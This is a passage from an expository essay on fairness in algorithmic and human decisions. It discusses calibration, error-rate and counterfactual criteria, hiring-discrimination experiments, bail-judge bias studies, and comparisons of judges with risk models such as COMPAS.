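Hedden supports the second premise by pointing out that the predictor ignores the rooms and uses only the label, which is plainly the relevant fact and not a proxy for the room. No other method could be expected to predict as well. In reply to the objection that the predictor cannot be unfair because nothing depends on its predictions, Hedden says that adding prizes and penalties would not make it unfair, and that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. His example is the Black historian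 John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat.

For the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
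|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share for whom the predictor says heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The impossibility proofs do not apply here because the base rates are equal. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. It is calibrated however the coins are arranged, because each coin's score is its true chance.

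Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, not whether the decisions that follow are fair. He allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and he does not think calibration guarantees fairness. He also grants that rooms have no history of oppression, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. Even so, a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates.

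*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), like Hedden, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long also thinks miscalibrated scores have the same effect as applying the wrong threshold. Suppose a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 50% in one group and 30% in another. A court that detains everyone who scores 50% then detains members of the second group at a lower level of risk.

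### People and their data

The best-known reply to Hedden's argument is that people differ from coins. Hertweck (2023) makes it in *People are not coins*, a summary of a paper written with Eleonora Viganò and others. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot learn a defendant's risk this way and has to rely on other people's records. Hertweck accepts that Hedden's argument is correct but denies that it covers predictions based on other people's records. Equal error rates might still be necessary for those predictions.

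This reply leaves the question open, and it may not answer another version of Hedden's argument. In that version, a predictor of reoffending gives everyone their true probability, and the experimenter then assigns people to the two rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, even though the rooms had nothing to do with the scores. The source of the predictor's data seems not to matter here, but the argument assumes that every score is right, which no developer can guarantee for a real model. A gap in a real model's error rates could come from differences in how risk is distributed within each group or from systematic mistakes about one group, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

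### Hellman on the balance of errors

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) objects to the emphasis on calibration. Equal predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness is usually about what the judge does. Hellman imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on the direction of its mistakes, which might give men better grades than they deserve.

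Hellman looks instead at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it can show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while under English legal tradition it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. It would be wrong to treat "blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and about 0.5 for white defendants.

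Hellman concedes that this ratio also depends on who is in each group, so a difference does not prove that the decision-maker weighed the mistakes differently. The coin predictor, for example, has a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to check the data for bias and to ask whether an earlier injustice caused the difference in base rates. Hedden also allows unequal error rates as evidence, so the two are closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about whether calibration is a matter of fairness.

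A tool with equal error rates can also lead the people who use it to treat groups unequally. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) considers a rational decision-maker who sees both the tool's output and the person's group. It proves that, outside special cases such as equal base rates, roughly equal error rates will sometimes give that decision-maker a reason to treat the groups differently. In the earlier example of a court that equalised its error rates, flags were right 80% of the time in group A and 65% in group B. A judge who detains people only when the risk is above 70% would detain flagged people in group A but not in group B.

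### Base rate tracking and similar individuals

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, the weaker criterion that compares average scores with base rates. His reason, given in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024), is that a fair predictor treats groups differently only as far as relevant differences between them justify. The coin predictor meets this criterion because the average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so Hedden's argument is not a reason to reject it.

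Base rate tracking can catch a bias that the weaker form of calibration misses. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50% of people with a score of 0.9 reoffend, and 40% of those with a score of 0.1. The scores are weakly calibrated because each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but they exaggerate small differences in risk. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have the high score, the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, a gap of 48 percentage points, while the base rates are 48% and 42%, a gap of only 6. The difference between the two criteria matters for COMPAS, which meets the weaker form of calibration according to *Reevaluating COMPAS*.

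However, Stewart and colleagues prove that strict calibration implies base rate tracking, so the lender who scores by neighbourhood passes this test too. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another relaxation of calibration, Spanning, which can hold alongside equal error rates when base rates differ. But strict calibration also implies Spanning, so the lender would pass that test too.

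In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead of groups, so that people who are similar for a given task receive similar scores. This criterion would count the lender as biased if similarity means having a similar credit record. Eva objects that someone first has to decide who is similar. If a second model measures similarity, that model might also be unfair, and equally accurate models might rate different people as similar.

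### Calibrated for which group?

Hedden's argument leaves open that calibration is necessary for fairness, but not everyone accepts that it is. The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard an ordinary employer as unfairly biased merely because the employer's judgments are uncalibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) disputes the usual reason for valuing calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever a person's group. Everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants with a score of 0.6 miss court, but only 30% of Black defendants over 50 with that score do. For a 55-year-old Black defendant, the score is calibrated by race but far too high by race and age. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and calibration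 by race does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because anyone can define a group of the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

The lender's scores are calibrated by ethnicity, but southern applicants with good credit records get a score of 20% even though only 5% of them default. Hu's argument shows that calibration by ethnicity cannot guarantee that an individual is treated fairly. The check is still useful because a developer can use it to find and correct a score that overstates the risk of a whole ethnic group.

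Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. In a variation of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B. Hedden would prefer better information, but if none exists, he is inclined to give up the requirement that predictors ignore group membership.

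### If the person's ethnicity had been different

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, compares a person with themselves instead of comparing groups. Let X(a) be the record a person would have had as a member of group a, and let f be the predictor. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for any two groups a and a′. US courts often reason in a similar way. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court required evidence that race had influenced a death sentence, and did not accept a statistical disparity as enough.

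It is hard to say what X(a′) would contain. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or a model rates as high-risk. If Bob had been white, would only his parents have been white, or his grandparents too? Would he have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood and gone to the same school? Critics such as Kohler-Hausmann object that nobody can change a person's ethnicity and hold everything else fixed, because such circumstances are part of belonging to an ethnic group. If everything else changes too, the answer depends on which alternative life the statistician imagines.

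One defence is to change only the ethnicity that the decision-maker perceives, as name-swapping experiments do. This fits the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination, as Hedden describes it. On that account, someone discriminates if they treat a person worse than they treat or would treat another, and their perception of the person's trait explains the difference.

Defining the test in terms of perceived ethnicity makes its meaning clear but narrows its scope. The test works well for a judge who sees a face or a language model that reads a name. It reveals little about a model whose inputs contain no direct sign of ethnicity, because the experimenter has nothing to change, so the lender who scores by neighbourhood would pass.

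### How the data arose

Anthis and Veitch use counterfactual fairness to choose between the group criteria. They argue that the right criterion depends on how ethnicity came to be associated with the outcome in the data, and they analyse three possibilities:

| Source of the association | Example | Criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, but ethnicity does not affect who commits them | Demographic parity |
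| The outcome affects who is in the data | Sick people are more likely to have laboratory tests, as are people of higher social status | Equal error rates |
| The inputs affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of people who became its customers, which depended on their finances and their group | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of a person's record that ethnicity does not affect. If police bias is the sole source of the association, this part has the same distribution in every ethnic group, and so do the predictions, so they satisfy demographic parity. If the outcome affected who entered the data, groups with more sick people in the data will differ overall from the others, but sick people will look alike across groups, as will healthy people, so error rates will be equal. If the inputs affected who entered the data, the groups may differ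 in their finances, but people with the same finances will repay equally often in every group, so the predictions will be calibrated.

Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding an invented protected group and each kind of bias to census income data. In each case, the gap on the matching criterion was at most 0.4 percentage points, while the gaps on the other two ranged from 8 to 82 points. They also found that fairness did not always reduce accuracy. When the labels contained errors, the fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary predictor. On data without the errors, the fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time and the ordinary one 80.3%.

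This explains well why the same criterion can seem right in one setting and wrong in another. But the equivalences assume that ethnicity has no effect on the true outcome and that no effects cancel out. A court's data probably combine unequal policing, selective arrests and some real differences in circumstances. Anthis and Veitch leave such cases to future work. A developer who guesses incorrectly how the data came about will choose the wrong criterion.

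### Accurate predictions of unjust differences

Even if the labels are correct and the base rates differ, the difference may result from injustice. Hellman gives the example of a model that uses schooling to predict reoffending. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a court that relies on the model uses one injustice to justify another. She calls this "compounding injustice", and it can happen even when the prediction is correct. A parole board does the same if it keeps someone in prison because childhood abuse has made them more likely to reoffend.

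Hedden replies that a predictor can lead to unjust results without being biased, because the fault may lie in society or in what people do with the prediction. He compares this to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to abandon it. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate predictor and pay reparations, reform criminal justice or change the threshold at which courts detain people.

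The separation is a reasonable account of where the fault lies, but it works as policy only if somebody also addresses the underlying inequalities. A court that adopts an accurate tool cannot improve the schools, and the defendant stays in jail in the meantime. But the court may be able to change what happens to people after the tool flags them. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible. A false positive does much less harm if it leads to help. Mayson also argues that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such measurements cannot justify coercion.

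Some critics go further and want to judge a system by its effects instead of its statistics. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

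Counting effects raises the question of whose welfare matters. The law professor Aziz Huq would include everyone in a minority group, not only the defendants, because victims of violent crime often belong to the same group as the offender. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group does not make up for unfairness to others. If an exam wrongly gives low grades to well-prepared men, other men may face less competition for jobs, but the exam is no fairer to the men who took it. Her objection is convincing about bias against the people being scored, but Huq's broader count may still be the better guide to whether a city should use the tool.

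### What "truly unbiased" would require

These positions set different conditions for calling a system truly unbiased:

| Position | What an unbiased system would have to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and Goel | Estimate risk as accurately as the available information allows and use one threshold | The system may have to use ethnicity |
| Hedden | Avoid treating anyone unfairly because of their group | An accurate system can be unbiased in an unjust society, but calibration cannot certify it |
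| Hellman | Weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for each group | Unequal error ratios call for an investigation, not an automatic verdict |
| Eva | Among other things, keep gaps in average scores in line with gaps in base rates | An auditor can show that a system fails, but not that it is unbiased |
| Kusner and colleagues | Make the same decision if the person had belonged to another group | The verdict depends on assumptions about what causes what |
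| Defenders of the perceived-ethnicity test | Make the same decision when only the signs of ethnicity change | A system can pass and still rely on proxies |
| Structural critics | Avoid adding to existing injustice | Nobody can judge the software apart from its use |

Under any of these positions, a vendor cannot establish that a system is unbiased by reporting one group statistic, except in the special cases that Anthis and Veitch describe. People who hold different positions can also disagree about whether a tool is biased but agree about what to do. If an accurate tool flags more Black defendants because more of them lack transport to court, Hedden could call the tool unbiased and a structural critic could call it biased, but both could recommend that the court offer those defendants transport instead of detaining them.

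## How far human decision-makers are from unbiased, and what brings them closer

Wanting to treat ethnic groups fairly does not make a manager unbiased in any of the three senses. In the plainest sense, the manager would have to ignore ethnicity, but nobody can forget a name at will after reading it, and people cannot reliably tell how much it affected their impression of an applicant. To check whether they would decide the same way if only the ethnicity were different, the manager would have to judge one application twice, under two names, without noticing. Equal error rates and calibration depend on outcomes across large numbers of people. The impossibility proofs apply to people as well as models, so even a manager who did ignore ethnicity could fail those tests.

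A biased manager may also see no sign of the bias. In the best-known US hiring experiment, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. At those rates, a manager who read 20 applications from each group would call back about two applicants with white-sounding names and one with a Black-sounding name, a difference that looks like chance. The gap was no smaller among employers whose advertisements described them as "Equal Opportunity Employers".

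### Identical applications under different names

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe the experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago, usually with four invented résumés each. They gave half of the résumés names that were much more common among Black babies than white ones in Massachusetts birth records. Because they assigned the names at random, only the names can explain the gap in callbacks. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience.

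A better résumé raised the callback rate for white applicants from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black applicants only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a rise that could be due to chance. This pattern could have happened if employers trusted Black applicants' credentials less, or if they stopped reading at the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the standard economic models of discrimination poorly explain their findings as a whole. They also used the education of mothers who had chosen each name to check whether employers were reacting to social class, and found little evidence that they were.

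In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) studied whether many firms discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Employers contacted about 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

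That is much smaller than the 50% advantage for white names in the earlier experiment, but weak evidence that employers have improved. The companies were unusually large and contacted applicants nearly three times as often, so the same percentage-point gap would produce a smaller ratio. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 in the earlier experiment.

The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and about one in 20 of the companies on that list should be there by mistake. Car dealers and repair chains were overrepresented among them. The average gap of 2.1 points therefore poorly describes most employers in the study, many of which treated the names nearly alike.

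Experiments in other countries have found a similar gap. In 2019, the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and colleagues compared 97 hiring experiments from nine countries in Europe and North America. Employers in every country favoured white natives over non-white applicants. White natives received nearly twice as many callbacks in the countries with the most discrimination and about 25% more in those with the least. France had the highest rate of discrimination, followed by Sweden, while the United States had one of the lower rates. French employers evidently still discriminate by name, even though France restricts the collection of ethnic data. In an earlier analysis of US experiments, Quillian and colleagues found no decline since 1989 in discrimination against Black applicants.

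These experiments measure the narrow kind of counterfactual bias, in which only the signal of ethnicity differs between applicants. They record only callbacks, not who gets the job or at what wage. They also miss discrimination through proxies, because both applicants have the same address and work history. They can't be used to study courts, because researchers cannot send in invented defendants.

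### New York's bail judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied judges using the same New York court rota as in their work on a race-blind bail model. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021) compares how often judges release Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct (a missed hearing or a rearrest). This is close to testing whether the judges have equal error rates for the two groups.

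Their data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Part of that difference could reflect a real difference in risk, which the economists estimated by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. A rough version of the calculation needs only a few of their figures:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
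| Released, followed by misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |

The gap is 6 points among people who would commit misconduct and 4 points among those who would not. The average, weighted by the size of each group, is about 4.7 points of the 7.2-point raw difference. After adjusting for when and where each case came to court, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull put the gap at 4.2 points, or 62% of a 6.8-point difference. The remaining 38% reflects the difference in risk.

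This was their most conservative estimate, and two other ways of extrapolating gave 79%. For the gap to vanish, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to be potential offenders, compared with 34.6% of white defendants, a difference nearly twice as large as the one they estimated. They found a similar gap when they counted only missed hearings, which depend less on policing than rearrests do.

About 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges could have been prejudiced, held mistaken beliefs, or used race as an accurate statistical clue. They could also have relied on proxies such as past convictions, although the gap shrank by only a sixth when the economists compared defendants with similar charges and records. Another model, which makes stronger assumptions about how judges decide, suggested both racial bias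 and statistical discrimination.

### Defendants at the margin

Another test is meant to detect only prejudice and mistaken beliefs. It builds on Gary Becker's argument that a prejudiced decision-maker must be giving something up. If a judge applies one standard to everyone, the riskiest white defendant the judge releases should be as risky as the riskiest Black defendant released. If the white defendant is riskier, the judge has held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

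Court records do not show which defendants were borderline, and averages are misleading because they depend on people far from the threshold, the same problem Corbett-Davies and Goel described with error rates. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) makes this objection to the many studies that compare average outcomes. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) avoids the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases.

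In an invented example, each judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants:

| | White released | White rearrested | Black released | Black rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70 | 14 | 60 | 12 |
| Lenient judge | 80 | 18 | 70 | 14 |
| Difference | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The strict judge's averages look fair, since 20% of the people released from each group are rearrested. But the lenient judge releases ten more people from each group, and these are the borderline cases. Four of the ten white defendants are rearrested, compared with two of the ten Black defendants. The judges were accepting a 40% risk from white defendants while turning away Black defendants at 20%. (The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge does.)

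In bail records from Miami and Philadelphia, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found that borderline white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than borderline Black defendants. Both Black and white judges showed this bias, so racial hostility doesn't explain it well. The economists instead suspect a stereotype. Black defendants were overrepresented among the few people at very high risk, and judges may therefore have overestimated the risk of Black defendants in general.

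Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) make the most serious criticism in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They prove that if judges weigh something researchers cannot see, the test can miss bias, indicate bias in a fair judge, or get the direction of bias wrong, even when researchers have perfect knowledge of the borderline cases.

Suppose a judge accepts a 40% risk from parents of young children, because detention would harm the children, and a 20% risk from everyone else, whatever their race. If three-quarters of the borderline white defendants are parents but only a quarter of the borderline Black defendants are, the average risks are 35% and 25%. The test would show a 10-point bias, although the judge applied the same rule to everyone. This could happen even if parenthood were equally common in the two groups, because the result depends on how many parents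 in each group have a risk near 40%. According to Canay and colleagues, the test is valid if judges behave as though they compare the expected risk with a cutoff that varies only with things researchers observe.

The criticism led Arnold, Dobbie and Yang to change their formal definition of bias in *Correction Appendix to “Racial Bias in Bail Decisions”* (2020). They had defined a biased judge as one who sees more benefit in releasing a white defendant than an otherwise identical Black defendant. The new definition compares only borderline defendants, who may differ in other ways, so the judge who spares parents counts as biased under it.

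Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the test on different grounds. If borderline defendants of different races differ in risk, the judge cannot have ranked people by an accurate prediction of misconduct and applied one threshold, whatever information the judge had. Hull calls any departure from that rule racial bias. He accepts that the test generally cannot distinguish hostility from mistaken beliefs or from the pursuit of some other aim.

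The disagreement is partly about a judge's job. If the law asks only for a prediction of misconduct, a judge who spares parents from detention departs from the law in a way that happens to favour white defendants. But under the American Bar Association's standards, which Canay and colleagues cite, judges should also consider the hardship that detention causes to families. The evidence from Miami and Philadelphia gives good reason to think that judges were not simply applying one threshold to accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence of prejudice, though concern for families could produce a gap of 22 points only if family responsibilities were very unevenly distributed among borderline defendants.

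Experience does not clearly reduce bias. In Miami and Philadelphia, full-time judges and more experienced part-time judges showed less bias. In New York, newly appointed judges had smaller gaps than their colleagues, and the average gap was larger in the second half of judges' cases than over the whole period. The two studies measure different things, but a court could not rely on seniority to eliminate bias.

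### Removing the name

Employers might reduce discrimination based on names by hiding them. In 2006, France passed a law requiring anonymous résumés at companies with more than 50 employees, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. Instead, the state employment agency ran a trial in 2009 and 2010. Participation was voluntary, and 62% of the invited companies took part. For each vacancy, the company was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary résumés or ones without the name, age, sex, address and similar details. The sample covered 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*.

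Anonymous résumés hurt the candidates they were supposed to help. The trial counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that anonymity widened the gap between their interview rate and that of other candidates from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and widened the gap in hiring by 3.7 points. The government dropped the policy in 2015.

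Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, who ran the evaluation, give two explanations in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). First, the companies that volunteered were already unusually willing to interview minority candidates, and anonymity prevented them from acting on that willingness. Second, minority candidates had more gaps in their employment records, and recruiters who could see a candidate's background seem to have held those gaps against them less.

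Developers face this same proxy problem when they delete an ethnicity column. If discrimination makes it harder for minority workers to find jobs, a year out of work is weaker evidence against them, just as prior convictions are weaker evidence against people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. A recruiter who cannot see ethnicity cannot allow for this. With anonymous résumés, the French volunteers were therefore less biased in the sense that they did not use ethnicity, but their results were less equal.

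The trial does not show what would happen if the law also required hostile employers to hide names. When local government offices in Gothenburg, Sweden, tried anonymous applications, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that applicants of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview but no more likely to get a job offer. Anonymity may only postpone discrimination until the interview, when employers meet the applicant. Whether hiding names helps minorities depends on how the employer was using them before.

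Prosecutors have tried the same idea. Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built software for a US district attorney's office that removes names, physical descriptions, places and other clues to race from police reports before a prosecutor decides whether to file charges. Readers of the edited reports struggled to guess a suspect's race. Charging rates barely changed, but the researchers had already found little sign of racial bias in that office's decisions. Since 2025, California has required its prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a redacted file. Redaction cannot remove any bias in the arrest itself or in what the officer, who saw the suspect, chose to write down.

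### Training and fixed criteria

Many employers and police forces prefer to train people out of their biases. Implicit bias training is meant to weaken associations that people hold without endorsing them. Psychologists measure these by how quickly someone pairs, for example, Black faces with unpleasant words. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced measured bias immediately, but none had an effect several hours to several days later. Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies in 2019 and found no evidence that changing these associations changes behaviour. An evaluation led by Robert Worden found no clear effect of New York City's police training on racial disparities in stops or arrests. Training may still teach people that the problem exists, but employers have little reason to expect it to change decisions.

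There is better evidence for changing the rules that decision-makers follow, although the results vary. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull cite research by Evan Rose on a reform that sharply cut prison punishments for technical breaches of probation, such as breaking a reporting rule without committing a new crime. The reform nearly eliminated the racial disparity in imprisonment among people on probation, without significantly increasing the disparity in reoffending. Technical breaches seem to have been weaker evidence of risk for Black people than for white people. The reform was like removing an input from a predictive model when that input adds more to the racial gap than to the model's accuracy.

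A written standard does not guarantee such a result. New York's judges received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, but the 4.2-point gap still arose because they were free to depart from the recommendation. Following the checklist strictly might not have closed the gap, because checklist items can be proxies for ethnicity.

In hiring, Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers than at companies that called from many. This is a correlation, and companies with central recruiting may differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that a human resources office with set procedures leaves less room for one manager's preferences.

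The most direct remedy is to measure the gap and require decision-makers to close it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used their estimates for each judge to simulate release quotas for each race. Quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut the average gap by 36%, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. No court has tried such quotas. They would require judges to take account of race, as the corrected bail model did, which raises the same legal problem of disparate treatment.

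### Inconsistency

People's decisions also vary, both from one person to another and within the same person, for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Two underwriters typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as the company's executives had expected. Daniel Chen and colleagues found that US asylum judges were slightly more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum in the previous case.

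The difference between inconsistency and bias is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose that a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk is

estimate = true risk + b + e

where b is an error that judges make about everyone in an ethnic group, and e is an error that varies from judge to judge and day to day, with an average of zero. Judges are biased if b differs between groups. They are inconsistent if e is often large. If the errors e are independent, the mean squared error of an average of n judges' estimates is b² + Var(e)/n.

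If judges overestimate one group's risk by 5 points, and their estimates also vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single judge's typical error for that group is about 11 points. A panel of four reduces it to about 7, but even a very large panel can't reduce it below 5. Second opinions and panels therefore reduce inconsistency but not a bias that all the members share.

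Inconsistency can look like bias in a small sample. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 3.5% of advertisers called back more Black applicants than white ones. Most of these advertisers may have had no preference for Black applicants, because employers who choose between similar résumés partly by chance will sometimes favour either group. But chance alone would favour each group about equally often, so the evidence of bias is that many more advertisers, 8.4%, favoured the white applicants.

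A decision-maker can also be consistently biased. Judges in New York varied widely in how differently they treated Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The standard deviation of this gap across judges was 3.7 points, and judges with a large gap in the first half of their cases tended to have a large one in the second half too.

Even where no judge is biased, inconsistency between judges is unfair to anyone assigned a strict one, and it can cause ethnic disparities. If strict judges sit in a courthouse that serves mostly one ethnic group, that group will spend more time in jail even though every judge treats all groups alike. New York's rota largely prevents this within a courthouse.

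## Humans and algorithms making the same decisions

Researchers have measured bias in New York's bail judges and in models that predict what defendants will do, but separate measurements don't show which is less biased. A fair comparison requires both to decide the same cases, because courts that buy software may see different defendants from courts that don't. It also requires the same measure of bias and the same overall release rate for both, since error rates change with the threshold for release.

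Comparing a judge with an algorithm is harder when they disagree about whom to release. Suppose each would release 70 of 100 defendants, and 60 people are on both lists. Court records show how the ten people released only by the judge behaved. The ten whom only the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Assuming that all ten would have attended court favours the algorithm, while assuming that the judge had good reason to detain them favours the judge.

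### Laypeople and COMPAS

Researchers can avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid two groups of 400 people online to predict which of 1,000 defendants in ProPublica's Broward County data had reoffended within two years. Both groups read short descriptions of defendants' age, sex, charge and criminal record. Only the second group also learned each defendant's race. Dressel and Farid then compared the majority prediction for each defendant with the COMPAS rating:

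| | Correct predictions | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, race hidden | 67% | 37% | 27% |
| Laypeople, race shown | 67% | 40% | 26% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 40% | 25% |

The laypeople had a 10-point gap in false positive rates even when they didn't know the defendant's race, presumably because they relied on criminal records. The gap was 14 points when they knew the defendant's race, and 15 points for COMPAS. *Psychological AI* concludes that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little experience of the task.

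That conclusion holds only under conditions that favour the workers. Dressel and Farid told them after each prediction whether it was right, and judges rarely get feedback that quickly. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when participants received no feedback.

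### Judges and a model in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a model with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained the model on New York bail records to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law at the time. The model used the charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

Their first test relied on the court's rota, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers start with the 83 and select for detention the 13 whom the model rates riskiest. They then compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom strict judges released. No outcomes are missing, because judges released everyone in both groups. The model's choices led to fewer missed hearings than the strict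 judges' choices.

This test only lets the model detain more people, so the study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which it could also release people whom judges had detained. The model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing people at the same rate as the judges, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. "Crime" means missed hearings, though the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime they checked, including violent crime. The simulation assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. If judges had noticed warning signs that weren't in the files, the real gain would be smaller.

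Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and more than half of those released did miss it. A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. It learned their usual standards without their day-to-day inconsistency.

Kleinberg and colleagues report that the gains are possible "while simultaneously reducing racial disparities", but this depended on adding a constraint. When the model ranked defendants purely by risk, about 90% of those jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 89% under the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for each racial group (demographic parity), crime still fell by about 23%, which preserved most of the benefit. But the court would have needed to use each defendant's race to set the thresholds, which risks a claim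 of disparate treatment.

### One measure of bias for both

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured whether judges and a race-blind model released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate, which the share of Black people in jail does not show. They compared the two on the same New York cases, with both releasing 73% of defendants overall. On this measure, the model was nearly twice as biased as the judges. The gap was 7.9 percentage points for the model, in their study of algorithms, and 4.2 points for the judges, in their study of bail decisions.

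The average hides an important difference, which the published estimates make it possible to work out:

| Release rate among people who | Judges, white | Judges, Black | Model, white | Model, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would miss a hearing or be rearrested | 59% | 53% | 65% | 49% |
| would do neither | 86% | 82% | 85% | 83% |

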